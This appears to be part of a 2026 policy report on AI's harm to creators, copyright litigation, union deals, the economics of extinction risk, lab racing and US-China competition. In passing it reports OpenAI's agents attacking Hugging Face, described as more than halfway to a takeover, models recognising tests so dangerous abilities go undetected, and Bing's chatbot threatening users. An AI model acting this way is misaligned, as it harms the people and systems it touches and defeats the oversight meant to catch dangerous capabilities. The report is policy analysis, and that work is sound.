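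Training the model and generating enough text for a novel typically cost $81 per author, about 0.3% of what the human writers would charge for a manuscript of that length. A person would still have to turn the raw text into a coherent book, and a good page is much easier to write than a good novel. The experiment is decent evidence that AI can compete with skilled writers on short pieces, but weaker evidence about whether readers will want novels they know AI wrote.

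According to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), many writers who learned that they had preferred AI's work began to value writing for the process and intention behind it. That may be a good reason to keep writing, but it doesn't give writers an income unless readers agree.

### Who is losing work?

In October 2022, NovelAI, a subscription service for writing with AI, added an image generator. Kim, Jin and Lee measured what happened next on Pixiv, a large Japanese site for illustrations and comics. The generator was good at single pictures but bad at keeping a character consistent from one panel to the next. Within weeks, AI accounted for about 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of comics, so the researchers could use comic artists as a comparison group.

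Illustrators who didn't use AI uploaded 10.1% fewer works than if they had followed the same trend as comic artists. The fall was 14.3% among those who linked to a site where they sold their work. Uploads fell most for illustrators who drew characters that AI users also favored, so competition was probably at least part of the cause. But these figures measure uploads, not income, and the AI generator involved is now very old. Comic artists may be more exposed today, since newer generators are better at consistency.

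Freelance writers have also lost work. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), Chin, Kala and colleagues found that advertisements for content writing on the freelance site Upwork fell more than twice as fast as advertisements overall between early 2023 and early 2025, while video and animation gained share. These are measurements, but the researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit from the idea that AI leaves plenty of work for freelancers. Independent research by Demirci and colleagues also found a decline in writing work, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). Postings for writing and coding jobs that AI could automate fell 21% relative to more manual work, and image-making jobs fell 17%.

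Skill may not protect freelancers from the effects of AI. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) describes research in which top-rated freelancers lost at least as much as everyone else. That fits Doshi and Hauser's result, because if AI lifts weak writers to the level of strong ones, clients have less reason to pay extra for strong ones.

Many freelancers use the AI tools they say are replacing their work. Of 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), 21 used AI and 16 said it was replacing work, with 13 in both groups. One designer said AI takes at most 15 minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days. If customers don't want many more logos, competition among faster designers will mostly push prices down.

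*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* found little sign that earnings had fallen through 2023 in the American artistic occupations most exposed to AI, and mixed results on employment. But the data end early, and occupation-wide averages can hide large losses among people who write product descriptions or draw stock illustrations.

Creators' organizations give gloomier figures. In a January 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to AI. These figures are self-reported, and members who had lost work were probably more likely to respond. CISAC, a confederation of societies that collect royalties, projected in December 2024 that AI would put 24% of music creators' income at risk by 2028. CISAC has a stake in the issue, and its forecast depends on how readily listeners accept AI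 music. They had not done so in large numbers by November 2025, when the streaming service Deezer reported that AI tracks made up about a third of daily uploads but only around 0.5% of listening.

### What the copyright dispute is about

To train a language model, a company first copies an enormous amount of text. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that Anthropic cut the bindings off millions of printed books to scan them, and took at least seven million copies from pirate sites. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The finished model can memorize passages, though it isn't a library of books.

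Copying a whole book without permission normally infringes copyright, but American law makes an exception for fair use. Judges decide whether it applies by considering the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. AI companies argue that copying books to extract patterns of language serves a new purpose and doesn't replace the originals. They point to rulings that let Google scan books to make them searchable.

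Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, disputes this in a brief against OpenAI. It argues that training doesn't transform the work, that companies could buy licenses in an existing market, and that knowingly using pirated copies should count heavily against them. The comparison with Google is also weaker than the companies suggest, because a search engine doesn't write rival books. But copyright doesn't protect an author's style, so a new story in that style may be legal even if it reduces the author's sales. In June 2025, two federal judges in California disagreed about whether such competition counts against fair use. William Alsup compared it to competition from schoolchildren who had been taught to write well, while Vince Chhabria thought that flooding the market with AI text could often defeat a fair use defense.

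| Case | Decision | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic (US) | Training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not | Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, with final approval in July 2026 |
| Kadrey v. Meta (US) | Meta won because the authors gave too little evidence of harm to their market | Binds only the authors who sued |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (US) | Using legal summaries to build a rival research tool was not fair use | An appeals court agreed in September 2026 |
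| Getty Images v. Stability AI (Britain) | An image model is not itself an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it | Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025 |
| GEMA v. OpenAI (Germany) | A model that memorizes song lyrics contains unlawful copies of them | A Munich court ruled in November 2025, subject to appeal |

The Anthropic settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and owners had claimed about 91% of them by July, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). It punishes piracy more than training, because under Alsup's ruling, a company that buys one copy of a book and scans it owes the author nothing more, however many customers use the model. Settlements also don't bind other courts.

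The Ross case produced the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, a post for the Copyright Alliance, sees the ruling as a bad sign for companies such as OpenAI. But the court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports. Ross's tool found legal documents and competed directly with the company whose summaries it used, whereas a chatbot has thousands of uses. The broader question of whether AI training is fair use remained open in November 2026, according to Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

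European courts haven't given artists a clear answer either. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain, so a company might avoid British law by training elsewhere. A German appeals court in Hamburg ruled in December 2025 that a nonprofit could lawfully copy a photograph while assembling a training dataset. This ruling doesn't conflict with the Munich decision, which concerned lyrics a model had memorized and could reproduce.

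### What bargaining won in Hollywood

The unions for Hollywood's writers and actors both went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and negotiated new four-year contracts in 2026.

The actors got more. Producers state in the contract that they don't intend to use a wholly artificial performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. They also can't replace an actor with that actor's digital copy during a strike. Arbitrators can enforce the first rule, and the union's leaders expect it to limit artificial performers to a few unusual cases, RedShark News reports. But "significant additional value" is vague, and a studio will surely argue that saving money counts. Members approved the deal with 91.4% in favor, according to Screen Daily.

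Writers kept their 2023 protections. A studio that licenses their scripts to train a commercial AI system must now also notify the union, which can ask to discuss payment (Writers Guild of America, *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*). The studios didn't agree to pay (Italy Meets Hollywood, *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios*, 2026). The difference between writers' and actors' terms makes sense, because a studio needs actors' cooperation to film them but usually already owns the scripts.

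These agreements show that bargaining can set detailed rules without a new law or stopping anyone from using AI. But they depend on unions' power to shut down production, which will shrink if studios can make films without union members. The freelancers who have lost the most work have no such union, and American competition law generally treats self-employed illustrators who agree on a minimum price as a cartel.

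### What can't wait for a judge

Most harm to creators is a poor argument for emergency restrictions on frontier AI. Existing models already cause this harm, so a pause in building more capable ones wouldn't bring back lost content-writing jobs. Courts can also order compensation for unpaid copying years later, unlike with an irreversible disaster. Authors who sued Anthropic in 2024 won a settlement within about two years.

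But a court can't compensate someone who doesn't know a company copied their work. Kim and colleagues note that training data are largely confidential, and American creators generally have only three years to sue. Legislatures should therefore quickly require companies to disclose which works they train on and where they got them, including for models already on sale. This would cost far less than a moratorium and would help rights holders negotiate licenses and bring lawsuits.

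Even if creators won full control over the use of their work in AI training, that wouldn't help a copywriter whose clients have switched to ChatGPT, because a model trained only on licensed books could still do the job. Congress could let freelance creators bargain collectively with large clients and platforms, but a client who no longer needs a writer has little reason to bargain. Writers who lose work this way need the same unemployment support as other displaced workers, and it would have to cover the self-employed, whom ordinary unemployment insurance usually excludes.

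## When does an uncertain danger justify acting before there is proof?

A court can make a company pay for books it copied years ago, but nobody could order compensation after a catastrophe that killed everyone. A government that waited for proof of that danger might act too late. Still, many feared disasters never happen, and governments can't restrict everything somebody fears.

The best-known answer is the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a mild form of it in the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992, agreeing that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't specify how likely the damage must be or how much a measure may cost. A stronger form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk. Under it, an AI company would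 have to show that a new model was safe before releasing it, or even before training it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction, because each carries some risk. If a regulator keeps a drug off the market until its safety is certain, patients the drug would have saved will die. If a country gives up nuclear power, it may burn more coal. People can apply the principle only by focusing on one danger and ignoring the others. Applied to AI, it would forbid building a system that might kill everyone, and would also forbid a ban that might deprive millions of people of a cure.

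Sunstein keeps a narrower version for possible catastrophes whose odds nobody can reliably estimate. In those cases, he thinks governments may reasonably choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, as long as this doesn't require giving up too much or create comparable dangers. That seems to favor not building superintelligence, because extinction is worse than losing cures, but only if a ban would work. If a ban only moved the work to a less careful developer, extinction would be the worst outcome either way, and the rule wouldn't help governments choose.

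### Keeping options open

Another argument for acting early is that people cannot undo some mistakes. Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of being safe, with a value of 100, and a 10% chance of being disastrous, with a value of −500. Launching it now is worth 40 on average (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500), which is better than never launching it. But suppose a year of research would reveal whether it is safe, and the delay would lower the value of a safe technology from 100 to 90. Waiting is then worth 81 on average (0.9 × 90), because nobody would launch a technology they knew to be disastrous. The difference of 41 is the value of being able to decide after the research.

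Either of two changes would reverse the answer. If the owner could withdraw the technology at the first sign of trouble and limit the damage to 20, launching now would be worth 88. If nobody learned anything from the year of research, waiting would be worth only 31. So anyone who wants a delay has to show that a mistake would be hard to reverse and that people would learn something useful during the delay. If Amodei is right that safety researchers could learn little from the models of 2023, the pause letter of that year did not meet the second condition.

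Restrictions can also cause harm that is hard to reverse. Even if Congress repeals a moratorium, people may already have died waiting for a treatment it delayed, and researchers who moved abroad may not return.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied similar reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, society learns over time how dangerous a technology is, so it should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later if no disaster occurs. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. This is a good argument for caution about putting AI in charge of power grids or weapons, but slow adoption doesn't help against a danger that arises inside an AI company before anyone has adopted the model.

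### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculated how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. His simplest model needs three numbers:

- g is how much a year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption. Jones uses 10%, about five times the usual American growth rate.
- d is the chance that the year of use causes human extinction.
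- v is the value of a year of life, as a multiple of a year's consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 each, so v is about 6.

Suppose the world is deciding whether to use the AI for one more year. Doing so would raise consumption by g in every later year. It would also bring a probability d of losing all those years, each of which is worth v. The gain and the loss affect the same people over the same future, so the size of the population and the length of the future cancel out. The extra year is worth it if:

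g > d × v, or v < g/d

As people get richer, v rises because another year of life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption. The world should therefore keep going until v reaches g/d and then stop.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Jones first assumes log utility, which means that doubling someone's income adds the same amount to their well-being whether they start out rich or poor. Then v equals a constant plus the logarithm of consumption, so at 10% growth it rises by 0.10 a year. If d is 1%, the stopping point is 0.10/0.01 = 10, and the time needed to get there from 6 is:

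(10 − 6) / 0.10 = 40 years

After 40 years, people would be about 55 times as rich. The chance that humanity would survive all 40 years would be e^(−0.01 × 40), or about 67%. So in this model, a one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable in return for that much wealth. Jones gets the same figures.

If the yearly risk d is 2%, the stopping point is 5. Since v is already 6, the world should not start using the AI. If d is 1.5%, the world should use it for less than seven years. Nobody can estimate the yearly risk precisely enough to tell these cases apart, and Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures.

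The answer also changes if extra money loses its value faster as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number called risk aversion, which is 1 for log utility. When it is 2, well-being has a ceiling however rich people become. If well-being is 6 today, it can never go above 7, while extinction would take away all 6. With d at 1%, the world should use the AI for only 4.5 years and accept a total risk of about 4%. When risk aversion is 3, the figures are 2.4 years and 2%.

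In Jones's second model, the world either never uses advanced AI or takes all of the extinction risk at once and enjoys the benefits if it survives. The table shows the largest risk worth taking. "Longer lives" means that AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
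|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If there is a limit to how much wealth can improve well-being, even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk of catastrophe. Longer lives justify much more risk, because a lower chance of dying from other causes offsets the chance of dying in a catastrophe. So Amodei's forecast that AI could double the human lifespan matters far more here than his forecasts of economic growth.

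We can't decide whether to go ahead from the model alone. The median AI researcher's estimate of a 5% risk is almost exactly the highest risk acceptable to someone with a risk aversion of 2 who expects growth but not longer lives. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, though he notes that many people would disagree. Those people would accept less risk than the limits in the table. He also leaves out the option of waiting while safety research makes AI less dangerous.

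### What would a year's delay have to achieve?

Jones's numbers can also give a rough answer about waiting. This is an illustration, and he doesn't do the calculation himself. Suppose a one-year delay costs the world a year of 10% growth that it never makes up, so people are about 10% poorer in every later year than they would have been. In return, the delay lowers the total risk of extinction by some amount r. It is worthwhile if:

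r × v > g, or r > 0.10/6 ≈ 1.7 percentage points

Whether a year's delay could achieve that depends on the size of the initial risk. The delay would have to remove a third of a 5% risk, but only a fifteenth of a 25% risk. If the superforecasters were right that the risk is 0.38%, the delay could not be worthwhile, because the total risk is less than the 1.7 points it would have to remove.

For a real pause, a threshold of 1.7 points is probably too high, because Jones's simple model assumes no growth without AI. If the economy would have grown by 2% anyway, the delay loses only 8% and the threshold falls to 1.3 points. It is lower still if the economy later catches up, or if people can keep using existing models during the pause. The post *‘The AI Dilemma’* extends Jones's model to pauses in more detail. In August 2025 its author reported an error in the code behind the original results and,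 after fixing it, found that pausing was best in some cases.

A delay could also lead to deaths. If a one-year delay led to a million, extinction would still kill about 8,000 times as many people, counting only those alive today. The delay would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in 8,000, or about 0.01 percentage points. If AI could prevent half of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, the threshold would still be only about 0.4 points. Longer lives matter so much in Jones's table because the alternative in it is never getting them. So Andreessen's point about lost lives is a strong argument against a permanent ban, but a fairly weak one against a short delay that makes AI safer.

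### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

A common objection to this kind of reasoning is that it could justify almost any sacrifice, because a vast harm multiplied by a tiny probability can still be large. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to kill trillions of people by magic unless a passer-by hands over his wallet. The passer-by can't be completely sure that the stranger is lying, so multiplying the harm by its probability seems to justify handing over the wallet.

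Jones's model mostly avoids letting tiny extinction risks block new technology, because it puts a finite value on survival. With a risk aversion of 2, the world should accept any extinction risk below 4.9% in return for 10% growth, so a one-in-a-million risk wouldn't justify giving up that growth. But for someone who cares about distant generations almost as much as about people today, the acceptable risk falls toward zero unless AI also lengthens lives. Without longer lives, even infinite wealth couldn't justify a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction to that person.

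We should be as suspicious of optimists' arguments from limitless benefits as of arguments from limitless harms. Under log utility, for example, well-being has no ceiling, so infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

The estimates for AI aren't tiny. Even 0.38% is about one in 260. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a better objection, that such estimates are meaningless without past cases to check them against (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). But this objection would discredit low estimates as much as high ones.

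The objection about tiny probabilities is most useful against laws that would barely reduce the risk. Its strength also depends on whether the same reasoning supports the opposite policy. The passer-by can ignore the mugger because, if he pays, some other stranger might just as easily kill trillions of people. But it is hard to see how hiding AI break-ins from the government would make extinction less likely.

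### Why companies might race toward a disaster they fear

Jones asks what would be best for everyone, but each AI company bears only part of the danger it creates. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable deal was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men in *Racing to Ruin*, one of several recent papers that use game theory to explain why such a deal is hard to reach.

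*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) explains why two rivals might each rush to release a powerful AI that could cause a global disaster. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the AI has a 50% chance of being safe. A rival loses 10 points by releasing it, the first to release a safe AI gains 100, and both rivals lose 1,000 in a disaster. Going first averages −460 points (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 − 10). Letting the other go first averages −500, because the loser gains nothing and still suffers any disaster. Going first is better by 40 points, and it would still be better by 40 if the disaster were a thousand times worse, because the expected loss from a disaster is the same whoever goes first.

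A rival that believes its own AI is safer has even more reason to hurry, and that reason gets stronger as the possible disaster gets worse. Several AI companies justify their work in roughly this way.

Tan assumes that the other side will release its AI anyway. If holding back persuaded the other side to hold back too, each would get 0 instead of −460. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this possibility in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can speed up or pause at any time, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge. When the danger is low, the firms always race. When it is high, racing can't last because a disaster would end both firms' profits, so they slow down without any government telling them to. In between, either outcome is possible. Slowing down is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built, as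 AI companies now can with their unreleased models.

Whether firms stop also depends on trust. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop, and if trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes. Letting firms quickly see whether a rival has stopped usually helps, but at middling levels of trust it can backfire, because a firm is then tempted to wait for its rival to stop first.

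Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much a rule setting a common pace for AI labs would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The model covers the period between AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common pace would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If just one lab slowed to that pace, the risk would fall only to 57%, because the other two would slow down much less.

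Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they aren't findings about the real world. A common rule would still help if racing carried a 25% risk, reducing it to about 4%. The benefit depends much more on what safety researchers can learn than on the starting risk. Gan assumes that a year of their work cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. If they learned nothing, a slower pace would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, so the best common rule wouldn't slow the labs at all.

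These models help explain how company leaders can sincerely warn of a catastrophe and still keep building AI. They also mean that a company's willingness to continue is poor evidence that the risk is acceptable. Rules that bind all companies could achieve much more than asking one to show restraint. Tan suggests making developers liable for disasters, or making the winner share the prize. Nobody could collect damages after extinction, but Tan argues that liability would still deter developers, because they can't know beforehand whether a failure would be survivable.

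### The evidence dilemma

Governments deciding when to act on AI face what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma", because AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that it might be impossible to reduce the risk after a sudden leap in capabilities.

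Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 report appeared in February and covered research published before December 2025. Its writers concluded that AI systems could not yet escape human control in a way that left people no clear means of regaining it. Five months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI regained control, so the conclusion may well have been right, but a legislator relying on the report that summer would have had little idea of what agents could already do.

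In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy", such as strict laws. They want research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what already exists. If a chatbot gives a would-be terrorist nothing that a search engine wouldn't, restricting the chatbot has drawbacks and protects nobody. The trial in which AI didn't measurably help novices in a biology laboratory is an example of such research.

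Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence makes AI look safer than it is. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. A dangerous system can also work well for a long time, as the space shuttle Challenger did on nine flights before it exploded. And industries with something to hide have often called for more research, as tobacco companies did to delay regulation for years. Casper and colleagues also say the 2024 paper did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies that AI rules might affect.

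The tobacco example shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but sometimes the evidence really is weak. Casper and colleagues make a better argument by distinguishing rules about what developers may do, such as a ban on a type of model, from rules about how they do it, such as requirements to register models, assess their risks and report incidents. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it makes registration and reporting more urgent because they produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. They acknowledge that registration may create some unnecessary paperwork but consider this downside practically negligible. A small company might disagree, but the rules could apply only to developers that spend a great deal on training.

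The two sides aren't far apart on this. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. But the two sides still disagree about how much proof a strict law needs, and the proof may never be conclusive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe, but warns that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire. It proposes preparing for some risks now and leaving others until relevant capabilities appear, partly because AI doesn't usually improve in large, sudden jumps.

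### Deciding in advance what counts as a warning

Governments can prepare strict measures without imposing them yet. In an "if-then" commitment, a company or government decides in advance which test result will count as a warning and what it will do in response. A law could say, for example, that if a model can break into a well-protected company network without help, its developer must keep it offline until outside inspectors approve the safeguards. People who disagree about the odds of disaster can support such a law, because those who think AI will never become that capable expect it to impose almost no burden.

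Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models. That year several developers added safeguards to new models because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They didn't wait for proof, which is sensible when being wrong could do so much harm. Acting before there is proof also has support in China. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include people from Alibaba and Huawei, recommends setting capability thresholds in advance for harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, and making sure that people can still take over from the AI or shut it down.

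A trigger for action works only if the test behind it is reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognize when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Companies that set their own thresholds can also move them. Outside testers and a legal duty to respond would help with moving thresholds, but only partly with models that recognize tests. The law should therefore require developers to keep safeguards in place when a test is inconclusive.

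The threshold also has to leave enough time to respond. If AI's time horizon keeps growing tenfold a year, a government that needs a year to respond would have to set its threshold at about a tenth of the level it considers dangerous. AI would already have crossed a threshold based on AISI's hardest hacking test. Legislators who want to wait for clearer warnings still need to choose the tests, hire the testers and pass the response into law before those warnings arrive.

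## Could acting quickly do more harm than waiting?

A government can choose tests and hire inspectors early without doing much damage if the danger turns out to be small. Restricting AI companies quickly is riskier because it might help a rival country, protect the largest developers from competition, or commit everyone to rules that address the wrong problem.

### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

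On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins." House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China" (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). At the United Nations nine days later, Trump called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026).

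On 23 September, Amodei and Altman asked the UN Security Council for international safeguards. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said at the same meeting that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it through new global institutions, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He said the United States wanted its allies to share in the benefits. He had rejected international control of AI at the UN a year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

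The argument behind these remarks is serious. China won't stop developing AI just because the United States does. If AI speeds up its own development, a small lead could quickly become a large one, and a Chinese government with the strongest AI could use it for hacking, weapons and surveillance. Chinese developers might also be less careful about losing control of AI. An American pause would then leave the danger in place and give another country control of the technology. Amodei accepts much of this argument, which is one reason he opposes stopping development.

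How much harm a slowdown would do depends on the size of the American lead over China. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months, but DeepSeek chose which tests to report, while CAISI committed to its tests in advance and kept some private. Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, ranging from 4 to 14.

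Other figures make the race look almost even. Caixin Global (2026) reported a Stanford estimate of a 2.7% gap in performance, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, put it at around 3%. But a small percentage can hide a large difference, because many tests are now too easy to separate the best models. Some of CAISI's results show this:

| Test | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
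|---|---|---|
| Difficult hacking exercises | 71% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| Advanced science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |

CAISI combines its tests into one scale, on which every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were higher by a factor of:

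3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5

On tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

AI model rankings can change quickly, though. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Artificial Analysis, which compares models, ranked it third that month. By mid-September, newer American models had pushed it to ninth, as ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports.

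Suppose American companies are eight months ahead of Chinese ones. If they stopped work while the Chinese companies carried on, the lead would disappear in eight months. If they worked at half speed, it would last 16. A rule that delayed each release by a month for testing would make the public models a month older but wouldn't slow research. So competition with China is a strong argument against a long moratorium that binds only American companies, but a weak one against requiring testing or disclosure.

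Even a slowdown may do less harm than this arithmetic implies. The United States accuses Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation", or training their models to imitate American ones. If much of their progress comes from imitation, slower American progress would give them less to copy. American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China can also protect the American lead without anyone having to hurry.

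The administration has itself shown that a short restriction needn't be disastrous. In June 2026 it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks, fearing people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards, and American companies still held the top places in September. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the administration had to use export control law because the country has no AI-specific safety law.

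Finally, being first only helps a country that controls what it has built. If a system escaped human control because its American developers had rushed, having built it before China would not protect the United States.

### China's own rules

China already regulates its AI companies, although Johnson's warning suggests that they are free of the rules he wants to spare American ones. Since August 2023, it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Since September 2025, it has also required labels on AI-generated content. American federal law has no such requirements, yet Chinese companies have stayed close behind American ones while complying with these rules.

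This is decent evidence that review before release doesn't ruin an AI industry. It is weaker evidence that China would accept a slowdown, because its rules mainly cover political content and don't limit how capable models can be. When China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, described the dangers of AI in September 2026, he stressed political rumors and hacking by hostile forces. China's leaders also want AI development to speed up.

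More than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures that month, but neither China nor the United States joined them. China is not opposed to international oversight through the UN, though, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Gold (2026) notes in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasts even with Xi Jinping's position. Trump was still rejecting calls for cooperation with China on the issue in October, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). It would be hard for each country to check that the other was keeping a deal, but Trump can't learn what China would agree to without asking.

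### Would new rules protect the biggest companies?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said Amodei's September proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes its own regulation to serve its interests. Large companies can benefit even from rules they dislike, because many compliance costs are the same for companies of any size. Suppose outside testing cost each developer $10 million a year. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, took in $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, so testing would have used up almost a tenth of its revenue, but only a tiny share of OpenAI's.

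Amodei's June 2026 proposal for compulsory testing and a government power to reverse releases is open to this criticism. Nobody can reverse the release of an open model, which anyone can download, because copies are already on other people's computers. A strict version of his proposal could therefore ban the most capable open models. Those models trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months in 2026, according to Epoch AI, so a ban would remove some of Anthropic's main competition. It might also leave countries that want to run their own AI with mostly Chinese models. At the September meeting, China's UN ambassador urged those countries to promote open models.

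The political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's fears are sincere but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that all his September proposals benefit Anthropic. Karpf says they would require rivals to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and that Anthropic could change its mind about the proposals when they became inconvenient.

Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with ongoing, employee-like access inside an AI company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that if evaluators earned a fifth as much for similar work, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company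 they were evaluating. If the industry's funders matched company salaries, the evaluators would have little independence, and Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

METR's October assessment of Anthropic supports Karpf, because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence. But an outside investigator described the attack by OpenAI's agents as more than halfway to an AI takeover, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to say.

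Karpf and Sacks both see self-interest in Amodei's proposals, but Karpf wants the government to enforce tougher rules, while Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if they were frightened and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". But one company slowing down alone doesn't reduce the danger much, and an agreement between competitors might break antitrust law. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this is why Amodei asked for a waiver. Sacks also suspects that the companies fear lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack. If he is right, they must think such an attack is fairly likely.

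Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". His question is hard to reconcile with Sacks's charge, since a rule harsh enough to bankrupt the leading companies wouldn't protect them from competition.

Regulatory capture is a good reason to write the rules carefully. Congress could charge large developers a fee and have a public body choose the evaluators and pay them with that money. Evaluators would have to wait a few years before joining a company they had assessed. Congress could also exempt small developers and pay for the testing of open models. None of this would take long to add to a bill.

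### Rules that come too early or too late

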